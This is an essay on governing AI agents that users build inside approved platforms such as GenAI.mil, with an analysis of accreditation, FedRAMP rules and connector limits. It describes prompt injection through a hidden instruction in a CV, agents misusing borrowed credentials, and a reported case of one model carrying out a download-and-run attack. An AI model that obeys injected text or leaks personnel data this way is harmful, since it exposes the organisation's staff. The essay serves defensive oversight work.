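# Product Approval and the AI Agents That Users Build Inside Approved Software

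## What a product approval covers and what an agent builder adds

Organisations usually vet software before they let their staff use it. Reviewers look at the vendor, the product's security and what happens to the data that goes into it. The review leads to a product approval, which is a decision that the organisation may use the product. Many approved products now contain an agent builder, a feature with which users create AI agents by describing them or choosing from menus, with little or no code. An agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a document search or a mailbox. The user who builds an agent is its maker, and is usually not a programmer. The approved product in which makers build and run their agents is the platform. A review that takes place before anyone uses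 the platform cannot examine these agents, because nobody has built them yet.

### GenAI.mil

The US Defense Department has tried this on a large scale. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial AI tools. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the announcement described the service as authorized for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must still protect. The first tool available was Google's Gemini. Three months later Google added an agent builder called Agent Designer, which *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presented as a way to automate repetitive administrative work without programming skills. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department),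 offered the tool to all three million personnel and told them they could share their agents with their teams for immediate use.

Pentagon workers built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, as of mid-April 2026, according to an unnamed official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. The official also gave a total of 1.1 million sessions and a current rate of about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one person using one agent once. That rate averages fewer than two sessions per agent per week. Use is far from even, since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, so many of the 103,000 must have sat nearly idle.

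The popular agents draft after-action reports and "staff estimates", the formal documents that set out what an operation will require. Others describe images in writing or analyse financial data. At Tinker Air Force Base, instructors showed a packed room how to build an agent that answers questions from a single document, such as the rules on dress and appearance, according to Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. The growth is partly due to enthusiasm and partly to pressure from above. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, as saying that staff were "pressurized to use it".

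Later counts are inconsistent. In May the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), in his *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the platform had "deployed" over 60,000 agents, well below the number that staff had "built" a month earlier. He did not explain the gap; perhaps makers had abandoned the rest or never published them. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that by July he was citing more than 100,000, which is the latest official figure. The newest and highest count, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page from about November 2026 sponsored by Google Public Sector. Google sells the tool, so the number needs official confirmation. It is also easy to confuse with a Pentagon official's estimate, given at a September conference, that the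 portal had about half a million heavy users, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. At the same conference Stanley said that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents.

Officials named several safeguards. A human is supposed to review what an agent drafts before submitting it. Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, praised a test and evaluation team that was working out how to assess the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, pointed to written policies and training, and compared the rules for AI with those for a web browser, which people can also misuse. But only about one in forty users had been trained, based on the figures in Stanley's May statement of more than 30,000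 people trained and 1.2 million users. The browser comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent, since a browser does not send e-mails by itself.

The unnamed official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited something more formal, the authorization to operate (ATO) that the agents run under. An ATO is a US government official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system. The official said that the ATO showed that "rigorous security controls" were in place, and added that the department was applying already proven governance to AI. Stanley said in the summer that getting an ATO can take up to two years. Users built the 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, all under one ATO. How much assurance that ATO provides about the agents depends on what the assessors were able to examine.

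### What reviewers look at, and what they leave to the customer

The authorization on GenAI.mil is at Impact Level 5. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon uses Impact Levels to grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and that Level 5 is the highest for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. The grade therefore describes where data can safely be held. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* similarly describes the company's own product in terms of authorized government cloud infrastructure, built-in safety controls and protections for the department's data. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the product joined the portal in August 2026 after months of security testing.

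Reviewers in companies and ministries ask much the same questions about a product. They ask who can log in and how the product checks this, and whether the vendor encrypts customers' data, which country it stores the data in, and whether it trains its models on them. They also ask what the product logs, whether the vendor's own staff can read a customer's files, and whether the vendor is likely to still be in business in three years. Much of this work only has to be done once per product, and US agencies can reuse each other's reviews of cloud services through FedRAMP, a government-wide programme.

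Reviewers also look at what the product does at the time of review, but vendors keep adding features. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the department's release on ChatGPT, which lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (assistants that users configure for themselves), "with additional features sequenced over time". Agent Designer, too, was added three months after its portal opened.

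The customer still chooses the settings of an approved product. For example, Microsoft leaves web search off in the government version of its office assistant, Copilot, until an administrator turns it on, so two agencies with the same approved product may be running tools that behave quite differently. The customer also decides which staff can use the product, what they may use it for, which of the customer's data they may enter, and who checks the results.

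The gap between approving a product and permitting a use shows most plainly in rules about data. A Navy memorandum notes that GenAI.mil has its Level 5 certification and may process controlled unclassified information. But the same memorandum forbids personally identifiable information and health information on the platform, as Executive Gov reports. Customers inside one department can even disagree about whether to allow the same product at all. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot, from its networks over cybersecurity and data concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

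### Certification and accreditation

The US government has had terms for this difference since 1985, when the Defense Department issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. It distinguished an evaluation of a computer product, made without regard to where the product would be used, from a "certification evaluation", which assessed whether a particular system had suitable protections for its mission and surroundings. Under the Orange Book, a good product rating did not amount to certification or accreditation of any system in use. Officials still had to complete those steps before the system could handle classified information.

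The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian agencies, defined the two later steps in its Special Publication 800-37 of 2004. Certification is a technical assessment of whether the system's security controls are in place and work as intended. Accreditation is a management decision in which a senior official reads the assessment, lets the system operate and explicitly accepts the remaining risk. NIST's 2010 revision renamed the steps "assessment" and "authorization". In everyday speech, people now call a product "certified" when they mean only that somebody has evaluated it.

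By these definitions, the ATO for GenAI.mil is an accreditation, which is worth more than a product rating. An official accepted the risk of running the platform in the Defense Department for unclassified work by the department's own staff, so the unnamed official's argument has some force. But an agent's setting is narrower than a department. It includes the instructions the maker wrote and the files the maker attached, none of which existed when the ATO was signed. NIST allows one decision, called a type authorization, to cover many installations, but only if they are identical copies of a system in environments the authorization specifies. The agents on GenAI.mil share a platform but are not copies of one another.

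### How a maker builds an agent

In a hypothetical case, a company has approved an office assistant that summarises documents and drafts e-mails inside the programs people already use. The assistant includes an agent builder. A recruiter at the company has 400 applications for one post and has never written code.

The recruiter begins with the agent's instructions. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a set of slides for technical staff, shows that a maker on GenAI.mil can answer a series of guided questions or fill in the design by hand. The recruiter's builder offers the same choice and produces a paragraph of plain English that tells the agent to read each CV, compare it with the job description, check whether the applicant has worked for the employer before, rank the candidates, invite the best ten to interview and send the others a polite refusal. The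 platform gives this paragraph to the language model every time the agent runs.

The recruiter next adds knowledge sources, the documents that the agent may consult. Here they are the job description, the company's hiring guidelines and a folder of CVs from people who did well in similar posts. When the agent needs information from them, the platform searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still misread a passage or invent something to fill a gap, so Olness's slides overstate the method's effect when they describe it as restricting the model to the text of the documents. The slides do tell users to check every citation against the original.

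With documents alone, the agent can read and write text. To do more it needs connectors, ready-made links through which an agent reads from or acts on another system. The recruiter picks two from a menu, one for the personnel files and one for the mailbox. On GenAI.mil, according to Olness, makers can connect an agent to the War Data Platform, which holds live logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. (Olness drafted the slides with an AI tool and labels some of the uses in them "visionary", so they are better evidence for what the designers intend than for what staff do every day.)

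The personnel system restricts access to its files, so an agent that uses a connector to reach them needs permission. An agent works with delegated authority, which means it uses the permissions of its maker, its current user, or a service account, an account that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. Olness's slides describe agents that use the current user's permissions, so someone who may not see a dataset on the War Data Platform cannot see it through an agent either. In the recruiter's company, the agent runs with the recruiter's permissions, which include access to the personnel files.

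The recruiter then chooses a trigger, the event that starts the agent. A trigger could be a typed request or a time of day, but the recruiter chooses the arrival of a new application in the jobs mailbox, so the agent now starts without anyone asking it to. Finally, the recruiter shares the agent by sending a link to three colleagues on the same team, who have their own vacancies to fill and can use it immediately.

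When a CV arrives, the platform sends the model the instructions, the text of the CV and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a request, such as looking up the applicant's name in the personnel system. The platform carries out the lookup and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent has ranked the applicant and eventually sent them an e-mail. The recruiter never specified the order of these steps. Unlike a macro, which replays a fixed list of commands, the model chooses the order on each run and may choose a different one for the next applicant.

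The ban on personal information on GenAI.mil would rule out this agent, but in the company it is allowed unless someone has written a similar rule. The reviewers who approved the office assistant may have carefully tested its e-mail drafting, document search and agent builder, but they would never have seen software that ranks job applicants.

### Four places to attach oversight

Oversight of the recruiter's agent could apply to the product, the agent, the use or the task. At the product level, the company reviews the office assistant, including its agent builder, and sets limits in the product on what any agent inside it can do. At the agent level, somebody reviews each agent and enters it in an agent registry, a list of the organisation's agents with each one's owner, permissions and status. At the use level, oversight applies to a use case, a specific purpose for which people use AI in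 a specific setting. Ranking job applicants is a use case, and it would bring the same duties whatever software did the ranking. At the task level, oversight applies to one piece of work, from request to result. For example, the agent gets permission to read these 400 CVs and write to these 400 people, and a run-time control, a check made while the agent works, blocks any message to anyone else before it is sent.

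The European Union's AI Act calls the party that supplies an AI system its provider and the party that uses it its deployer. A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. For the office assistant, the provider is clearly the software company and the deployer is the recruiter's employer. But someone who works for the deployer gave the recruiter's agent its purpose, which the software company never stated.

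## How a user-built agent can go beyond what was reviewed

The recruiter's agent runs inside an approved office assistant, but that does not by itself mean the company has approved the agent. Each agent that the platform lets a maker build is a configuration, meaning a particular set of instructions, knowledge sources, connectors, permissions and trigger. For the approval to guarantee that no agent can do anything worse than the reviewers accepted, every permitted configuration must behave acceptably. Reviewers test only a few, perhaps three sample agents, and those tests don't show that the rest behave acceptably.

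Testing some agents may not show how others will behave. A bridge that has carried forty tonnes will carry thirty because the lighter load is a milder version of the same test, but an untested agent may not be a milder version of a tested one. A single permitted configuration that misbehaves is enough to show that approving the product does not keep every agent built in it within acceptable limits, though it does not show that most agents misbehave. Many of those on GenAI.mil probably do nothing riskier than answer questions about dress and appearance.

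An agent can differ from what the reviewers tested because of what its maker wrote, which parts the maker combined, which permissions the agent borrows, and which steps the model chooses while it runs.

### The configuration is a program

The paragraph of instructions in the recruiter's agent is a program by a reasonable definition. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines a program as a set of specifications that can accept variable inputs and that a computing device can execute. A prompt fits this definition if somebody writes it in advance and a model later runs it on new inputs, as with the recruiter's paragraph, which the model will run on 400 different CVs. Custom GPTs and tool-using agents therefore count, but a one-off conversation with a chatbot does not.

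Approving an agent builder is much like approving a spreadsheet application without seeing the spreadsheets people make with it. A company that approves Excel has checked the vendor and the software, but not the workbook in which somebody calculates the staff bonuses, which can be wrong even when Excel works perfectly. In early 2021 Microsoft Research described Excel as the world's most widely used programming language, with about ten times as many people writing its formulas as there are programmers in C, C++, C#, Java and Python combined. The LAMBDA function, which Microsoft announced in December 2020, lets users define their own functions and made the formula language Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle express any computation. Computer scientists proved long ago that no general method can tell, for every program in such a language, whether it will behave in a given way, so even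 a very large review team could not vet all possible spreadsheets in advance.

But an agent is less predictable than a spreadsheet. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, and anyone who opens the workbook can trace the calculation. *Skillware* (2026), which proposes treating stored instructions as a kind of software, points out that natural language guides a model without the fixed grammar or determinism of a programming language. The recruiter's paragraph is easy to read, but it is harder to predict what the model will do with it. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who build software from prompts and found that even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form a reliable picture of how the model would respond. Small details of wording mattered. Models have improved since those interviews, but most makers, unlike the interviewees, are not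 developers.

The recruiter's instructions tell the agent to check whether an applicant has worked for the employer before, but not what to do with the answer. A personnel file holds the dates of employment and may also hold a disciplinary note or a record of seven months' sick leave. The model might count earlier service in the applicant's favour, ignore it, or mark the applicant down for the sick leave, which would be unlawful in many countries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this a specification-execution gap, the difference between what somebody meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it at run time. The fault lies in the recruiter's own wording, which no review of the office assistant covers.

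### Safe parts can make an unsafe agent

The reviewers may have tested both of the recruiter's connectors and found nothing wrong with either. Together, though, the connectors give the agent private data (the personnel files), untrusted content (the CVs, since anyone can send one and write anything in it) and an outbound channel (the e-mail it sends).

An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to look up the company's finance staff and include their home addresses in its reply. The model receives the CV as text alongside the recruiter's instructions and cannot reliably distinguish between the two. Security researchers call this prompt injection and have demonstrated it on commercial products. The theft works only if the agent has access to the personnel files, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send e-mail outside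 the company.

Vetting each part separately will miss what the parts can do together. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a case study with two tools, one that reads a database and one that updates projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each tool passed vetting because neither could both read sensitive data and send it elsewhere, but an agent with both tools could.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general proof that joining two safe sets of abilities can produce an unsafe one. Suppose the forbidden result is personnel data leaving the company, and that this requires both the ability to read personnel files and the ability to send e-mail. An agent with only one of these abilities is safe, but an agent with both can send the data out. The mathematics is not new, as Spera acknowledges, and security engineers have known the pattern for decades. Abilities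 that work only in combination are also common. Spera found that about 43% of 900 recorded agent runs from two public test collections contained at least one step that depended on several abilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a flight once the agent has both a price and a visa check.

#### Counting the combinations

A hypothetical platform with 30 approved connectors shows how quickly the number of dangerous combinations grows. Ten connectors read private data, eight bring in untrusted content, six send data out, and six do none of these. A maker can put any five of the 30 into an agent, which allows 142,506 different agents.

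To count the agents that hold all three ingredients, start with the total and take away those that lack one:

- 15,504 agents have no private data, because all five connectors come from the other 20.
- 26,334 have no untrusted content (five connectors from 22).
- 42,504 have no outbound channel (five from 24).

These add up to 84,342. But an agent that lacks two ingredients appears in two of the groups, so subtracting all three groups removes it twice. The count has to put these agents back once:

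- 792 lack both private data and untrusted content (five from 12).
- 2,002 lack both private data and an outbound channel (five from 14).
- 4,368 lack both untrusted content and an outbound channel (five from 16).

These come to 7,162. That leaves the six agents made up entirely of connectors that do none of the three things. The subtraction removed them three times and the correction put them back three times, so they are still in the total and have to come out:

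142,506 − 84,342 + 7,162 − 6 = 65,320

So 46% of the possible agents have all three ingredients, although every connector passed its own review. The share rises from 12% for agents with three connectors to 91% for agents with ten. A more cautious company might also test the connectors in pairs, but all 435 pairs would pass because no two of these connectors can supply all three ingredients.

Real makers do not choose connectors at random, so the share on a real platform could be well above or below 46%. Real connectors also do more than one thing. A mailbox brings in outside text and sends messages, so the recruiter's agent needs only two connectors to have all three ingredients.

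#### What happens in a real collection

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts risky combinations of skills on ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are bundles of instructions and scripts that add abilities to a coding assistant. The paper defines ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of these combinations on their own. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because the two skills together completed a forbidden combination.

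The scanner matched patterns in text and raised many false alarms. When the researchers had a person check 200 of the flagged cases, about 18% of the flags, after weighting, were real risks. With one further assumption, that means roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600, were real risks. The 46% in the invented example is an upper limit, like the scanner's 22%, because it counts agents that could leak data, whether or not they would.

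Whether an agent does what its parts allow also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues directly asked three of Anthropic's Claude models to download a file and run it, using skills that made this possible. Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials and completed it in 36. Opus 4.7 downloaded the file but did not run it, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control that changed only the skills, compliance was highest with no skills at all. A company could take some comfort from a model that refuses, but its approval would then depend on the model's behavior, which the vendor can change.

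An agent can also disclose something sensitive when nobody is attacking it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines agents that use ordinary tools to carry out an innocent request and combine results that each reveal little into a sensitive conclusion the task did not require. A former employee's CV might show an eight-month gap, and their personnel file might show a switch to half-time work just before it. The recruiter's agent could infer a serious illness and mention it in a ranking that three colleagues read.

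### The agent borrows its maker's access

Those three colleagues may have no right to open personnel files, but when one of them asks the agent about a former employee, it signs in as the recruiter and returns the answer.

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's main tool for building agents. Microsoft warns in its documentation that if an agent's maker connects a tool with their own credentials, people who use the agent may retrieve information or carry out actions that only the maker's account permits. By default, makers can choose between their own credentials and those of the current user.

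Makers can have ordinary reasons for lending an agent their own access. Duffy (2026), a maker who posted on a Microsoft support forum, had read-only access to ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, and wanted everyone who used the agent to get answers from ServiceNow. A coworker pointed out the setting that made this possible. Sharing access this way is quicker than arranging it for each person who might use the agent.

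*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) treats the use of borrowed authority as proper when the person making the request is entitled to bring about the result. A shopper has no access to a bank's systems but is entitled to make a payment, so a payment service acts properly when it moves the money. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that entitlement. A colleague filling a vacancy may well be entitled to learn that an applicant used to work for the company, but probably not to see the applicant's old salary or disciplinary record, which the agent can supply just as easily. An applicant who sends in a CV is entitled to a reply, but certainly not to a search of other people's files.

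The systems the agent connects to can do little about this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment. In the recruiter's company, the personnel system would likewise receive a correct login from an authorised user, and its log would show the recruiter's name even if someone else had asked the question.

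Administrators can require every agent to use the current user's credentials instead. Colleagues who use the recruiter's agent would then have only their own permissions. But according to Microsoft, agents that start on a schedule or run in the background will fail under this setting, because nobody is there to sign in. The recruiter's agent starts when an application arrives, so it would stop working. The setting also doesn't prevent prompt injection, since an agent with only the current user's permissions can still use them to follow a stranger's instructions.

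### The same task can take different paths

Even a reviewer who examined the recruiter's finished agent, with its instructions, connectors and permissions, could not say exactly what it would do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes what an agent does on a task as an execution path, a sequence of steps. Each step may be a call to the language model, the use of a tool, or a handover to another agent. The output of a model call can vary even when the input is the same. Because that output determines the next step, the whole path can vary, so "there is no single behavior to verify".

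On one run, the recruiter's agent might read a CV, look up the applicant's full name in the personnel system, find nothing, rank the applicant and send an invitation. On another run with the same CV, it might search for the surname alone, get three matches, and open all three files to see whether any belongs to the applicant. It then gives the applicant the same rank and sends the same invitation, but it has read the files of three people who never applied, and their contents were in the model's context when it wrote to someone outside the organization.

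In such cases, the harm comes from the sequence of actions. Reading a database and sending an e-mail are each harmless alone, but an e-mail sent after the database is read may leak its data. Ordinary access rules cannot separate good sequences from bad ones, because the agent has permission for both steps. Checking the final result helps little more. *GraphACM* (2026), a proposal for measuring how consistently agents behave, notes that a score for the final outcome shows little about the actions that led to it or whether the agent would succeed again.

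Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper leaves open how much paths vary in practice. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an e-mail, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The average was 0.87 on a scale where 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order. The details that the agents gave to the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less closely, at 0.69, and that figure fell to 0.52 for vague requests. The models were older, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so a live mailbox would add more variation.

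The agents in the experiment mostly did foreseeable things, which counts against the more sweeping claims about agents, such as those in *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026). That paper argues that an agent's original developer cannot foresee any of its intermediate actions, and that tests that compare an output with a known baseline cannot reliably validate the agent. Yagubyan also found that failures were more common when the choice or order of tools changed, but not when the details changed. This is only partly reassuring for the recruiter, because the details of an e-mail include the address it goes to.

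An agent that nearly always takes the same path poses a different problem for reviewers, because a handful of test runs will probably show only the usual path. Suppose the recruiter's agent takes a harmful path on one run in a hundred, independently each time. The chance that ten test runs all look fine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Over 400 applications, though, the chance of at least one harmful run is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. This is why Kaptein and colleagues, some of whom work for the company whose product their paper describes, want software to check each step against the path so far before the step takes effect.

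### When the approval does bound the agents

The argument fails for a platform that permits only harmless configurations, because approval of such a platform does limit what its agents can do. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set of abilities is also safe. If an agent with all of the platform's connectors switched on cannot reach a forbidden result, then no agent with only some of them can. Reviewers can therefore test that one agent instead of checking every agent separately.

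On the invented platform, the company could remove the six connectors that send data out. Makers could still build 42,504 different five-connector agents from the remaining 24, and none would have an outbound channel. One check of the 24 together would be enough, as long as the reviewers noticed every way data could leave. A web search, for example, brings content in but also sends the search terms to an outside company.

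Spera's result assumes that every part of an agent adds an ability. If a part is instead a safeguard, such as requiring a person to confirm each e-mail, removing it can make a safe agent unsafe, so the platform must not let makers remove it. The result also covers only what the reviewers thought to forbid. For example, even an agent with no connectors can rank applicants unfairly from a folder of CVs. The bound also holds only until the vendor adds a feature.

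Microsoft's own IT organisation roughly follows this approach. Employees need no review to build knowledge-only agents, which search documents and websites and answer questions, though the IT organisation will act on requests to take one down. These agents can hold private data and untrusted content but cannot act in other systems. Agents that can act in other systems need reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI before they enter the company-wide catalogue.

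An agent on a knowledge-only platform loses most of what separates it from a search box. The recruiter's agent could still compare CVs with the job description and draft a ranking. It could not look up applicants in the personnel system, start by itself when an application arrived, or send anything, so the recruiter would have to upload the applications and write to 400 people by hand. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that some accepted a similar trade-off for agents that deal with customers, keeping control by giving them narrow tasks and strict limits. The recruiter would be harder to persuade, having built the agent to get rid of the lookups and e-mails.

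## The case for approving the product and limiting the platform

An organisation can review the product once and then set limits inside it that every agent must obey. The bluntest way to do this is to remove every connector that sends data out. Supporters of this approach can argue that nobody has time to look at each agent, and that the platform is the only thing all the agents have in common. This argument does not assume that reviewers can foresee each agent.

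The number of agents supports limiting the platform rather than reviewing each agent. Staff built more than 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil in under five weeks. Reviewing them at one hour each would keep one person busy for about 57 years. An administrator who switches off a connector removes it from every existing agent and any built later.

Product reviews are slow too, but buyers can share them. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is the largest attempt to do this. By its own account, it was in crisis in late 2024. Approvals took more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). That is about 27 a year, which makes sense only if many agencies rely on each review.

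Pentagon officials and platform vendors make similar arguments. The officials cite GenAI.mil's ATO as assurance about the agents on it. Microsoft describes its overall strategy for its own staff's agents as governing "at the container level", by controlling the environment around them. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer this approach, since customers who must review every agent will build fewer of them.

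### One review for many agencies

Suppose the recruiter's employer were a federal agency that wanted to buy the office assistant. The vendor would already have documented the assistant's security, independent assessors would have checked the evidence, and another agency or FedRAMP's director would have signed the result. By law, the recruiter's agency would have to presume that the assessment is adequate for its own decision, up to the level of sensitivity that the assessment covered. *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process*, a policy from the White House Office of Management and Budget, calls this the presumption of adequacy. It applies only while the vendor meets FedRAMP's continuing requirements.

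An agency can overcome the presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for more security, for example because a particular law applies to its use of the system. It can also do so by finding that the existing evidence is wholly or substantially deficient, but then it must document why.

FedRAMP published its final Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and they become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The part on agencies took effect earlier, on 4 July. It forbids agencies to require additional information or materials from a certified service unless the agency head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies may still ask general questions.

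The rule's heading, "No Additional Security Requirements", is broader than its wording. The rule restricts only what an agency demands from the vendor, so the agency can configure the product as strictly as it likes. The recruiter's agency could bar all agents from the personnel files without asking anyone. But if it wanted the vendor to provide extra test results for the agent builder, someone senior would have to justify the request.

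In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains that "far too many people" took its authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. It now calls the result a certification and has replaced the low, moderate and high impact levels with classes A to D. Each agency must still complete its own authorization to operate (ATO). The Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff in a July memorandum that a cloud service must meet the department's own security requirements before it goes into operation, whatever its FedRAMP status (VA, 2026).

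The assessment probably covers an agent builder. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the vendor must identify everything in its service that is likely to handle federal customers' data or affect that data's security, and a tool that feeds such data to a model plainly qualifies. But the scope rules do not mention what customers later build with the service.

Outsiders also cannot easily check how many agencies share each review. FedRAMP's public marketplace stopped showing reuse figures in July, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026).

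### When the vendor changes the product

An approval that many agencies share is useful only while it still describes the product. Vendors used to need the government's permission for significant changes. In February 2026 FedRAMP let them switch to notifying agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argued that the old requirement had been one of vendors' largest incentives to build separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* (April 2025) had already set out the principle that an authorization includes the authority to make most changes without asking first.

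Under the final rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the vendor decides which of four classes a significant change belongs to.

| Class of change | Example | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | Nothing; FedRAMP discourages formal notices |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
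| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way from existing ones | Notify agencies of initial plans 30 business days before starting and of final plans 10 business days before |
| Certification class change | Moving the whole service from one class to another | Undergo a new assessment |

For a transformative change, the vendor must also notify agencies within five business days of finishing the work and again within five business days of checking it. In an emergency, the vendor may make the change first and supply the paperwork later.

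Adding an agent builder with connectors appears to be a transformative change because it lets a model act on federal data that the product previously only stored or displayed. It also meets one of FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change, that it alters the service's risk profile or requires customers to take significantly different actions. Someone at the agency now has to decide which connectors to allow and who may share agents.

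A vendor could still argue that the change is "adaptive" if the builder produced nothing but knowledge-only agents, which would run an approved model over documents that the service already holds. FedRAMP treats larger-than-usual feature improvements as adaptive unless they amount to a major new service. The vendor must explain its choice in the notice and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect, but nobody has to approve the choice beforehand.

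The classification determines when the agency learns of a change. The vendor gives about six weeks' warning before a transformative change but has two weeks after an adaptive one to tell anyone. At the pace of GenAI.mil, staff could build more than 40,000 agents in those two weeks.

New models are a harder case, because FedRAMP's own example classes them as adaptive changes, which a vendor can make first and report to the agency afterwards. Some models refuse attacks that others carry out, so an agency might approve an agent builder whose only model refuses them, and later find that users have switched their agents to a cheaper model that complies.

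None of these classes applies to the recruiter's agent, because the rules bind the vendor, and the vendor changes nothing when a customer's employee builds an agent.

The official who signed the ATO therefore accepts the risk of future changes. An earlier pilot version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, explicitly stated that such officials "are expected to account for the risk". This makes sense for security patches, since waiting for permission leaves a known hole open. It makes less sense for an agent builder, where a delay of a few weeks does little harm and the feature may change what the product can do to an agency's data. An agency cannot veto a change under the notification rules, and withdrawing its ATO would mean losing the whole product. A switch for each new feature, off by default, would let the agency decline the feature and keep the product. Microsoft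 already handles web search this way in the government version of Copilot.

### Limits inside the platform

An administrator at the recruiter's company could limit agents at several points between when someone starts building one and when something goes wrong.

The earliest limit is the connector menu. The administrator uses an allowlist to choose which connectors makers can use. If the personnel system is not on the list, the recruiter cannot connect an agent to it. The administrator can also allow a connector but restrict what it connects to, such as which SharePoint sites (shared document stores) an agent can reach. Microsoft calls this endpoint filtering.

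Different staff need different tools, so the administrator can divide the platform into environments, which are separate workspaces with their own connectors, data and rules. Microsoft advises customers to create environments based on what people want to build and what data they want to use. A company might let agents read personnel files in the environment for its personnel staff but not in the one for everyone else. Microsoft's own employees who build simple agents for themselves all get the same tools, and software does most of the checking.

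A data policy governs which connectors a maker may combine. The administrator sorts connectors into groups, often called "business" and "non-business", and the platform blocks any agent that uses connectors from both. Of these limits, only this one is aimed directly at the risk that components which are safe on their own become unsafe when combined.

Sharing limits apply once the agent exists. At Microsoft, a maker in a personal development environment can share an agent by link with up to ten people. A limit like this would stop the recruiter's borrowed access from spreading through the company, but the three colleagues the recruiter wants to share with would still get it.

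Logs come last. They record which agent used which connector and when. They do not prevent anything, but if a connector turns out to leak data, the company needs them to find the agents that used it.

Professional teams use similar limits on agents they build themselves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents in everyday use, reports that 69% of surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Six teams let their agents read from other systems but not change anything in them. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get past these limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. An administrator's settings therefore depend on the connected systems to enforce them.

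Even for its own staff, Microsoft supplements such limits with individual reviews of the more powerful agents. It writes that because agents are so diverse, "generalized governance will only get you so far". This admission is more credible because Microsoft sells the platform and would benefit if the limits were enough.

### What a mixing rule would achieve

The invented platform with 30 connectors shows how much a data policy can do. Of the 142,506 possible agents with five connectors, 46% had all three dangerous ingredients.

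Suppose the administrator now forbids any agent to combine one of the ten connectors that read private data with one of the six that send data out. The other 14 connectors may go with either. Makers can still build two sorts of agent:

- 42,504 have no outbound connector.
- 15,504 have no private data.

The 2,002 agents that have neither appear in both counts, so the total is 42,504 + 15,504 − 2,002 = 56,006. None of these has all three ingredients, so a single rule has cut the share that do from 46% to zero without anyone reviewing individual agents.

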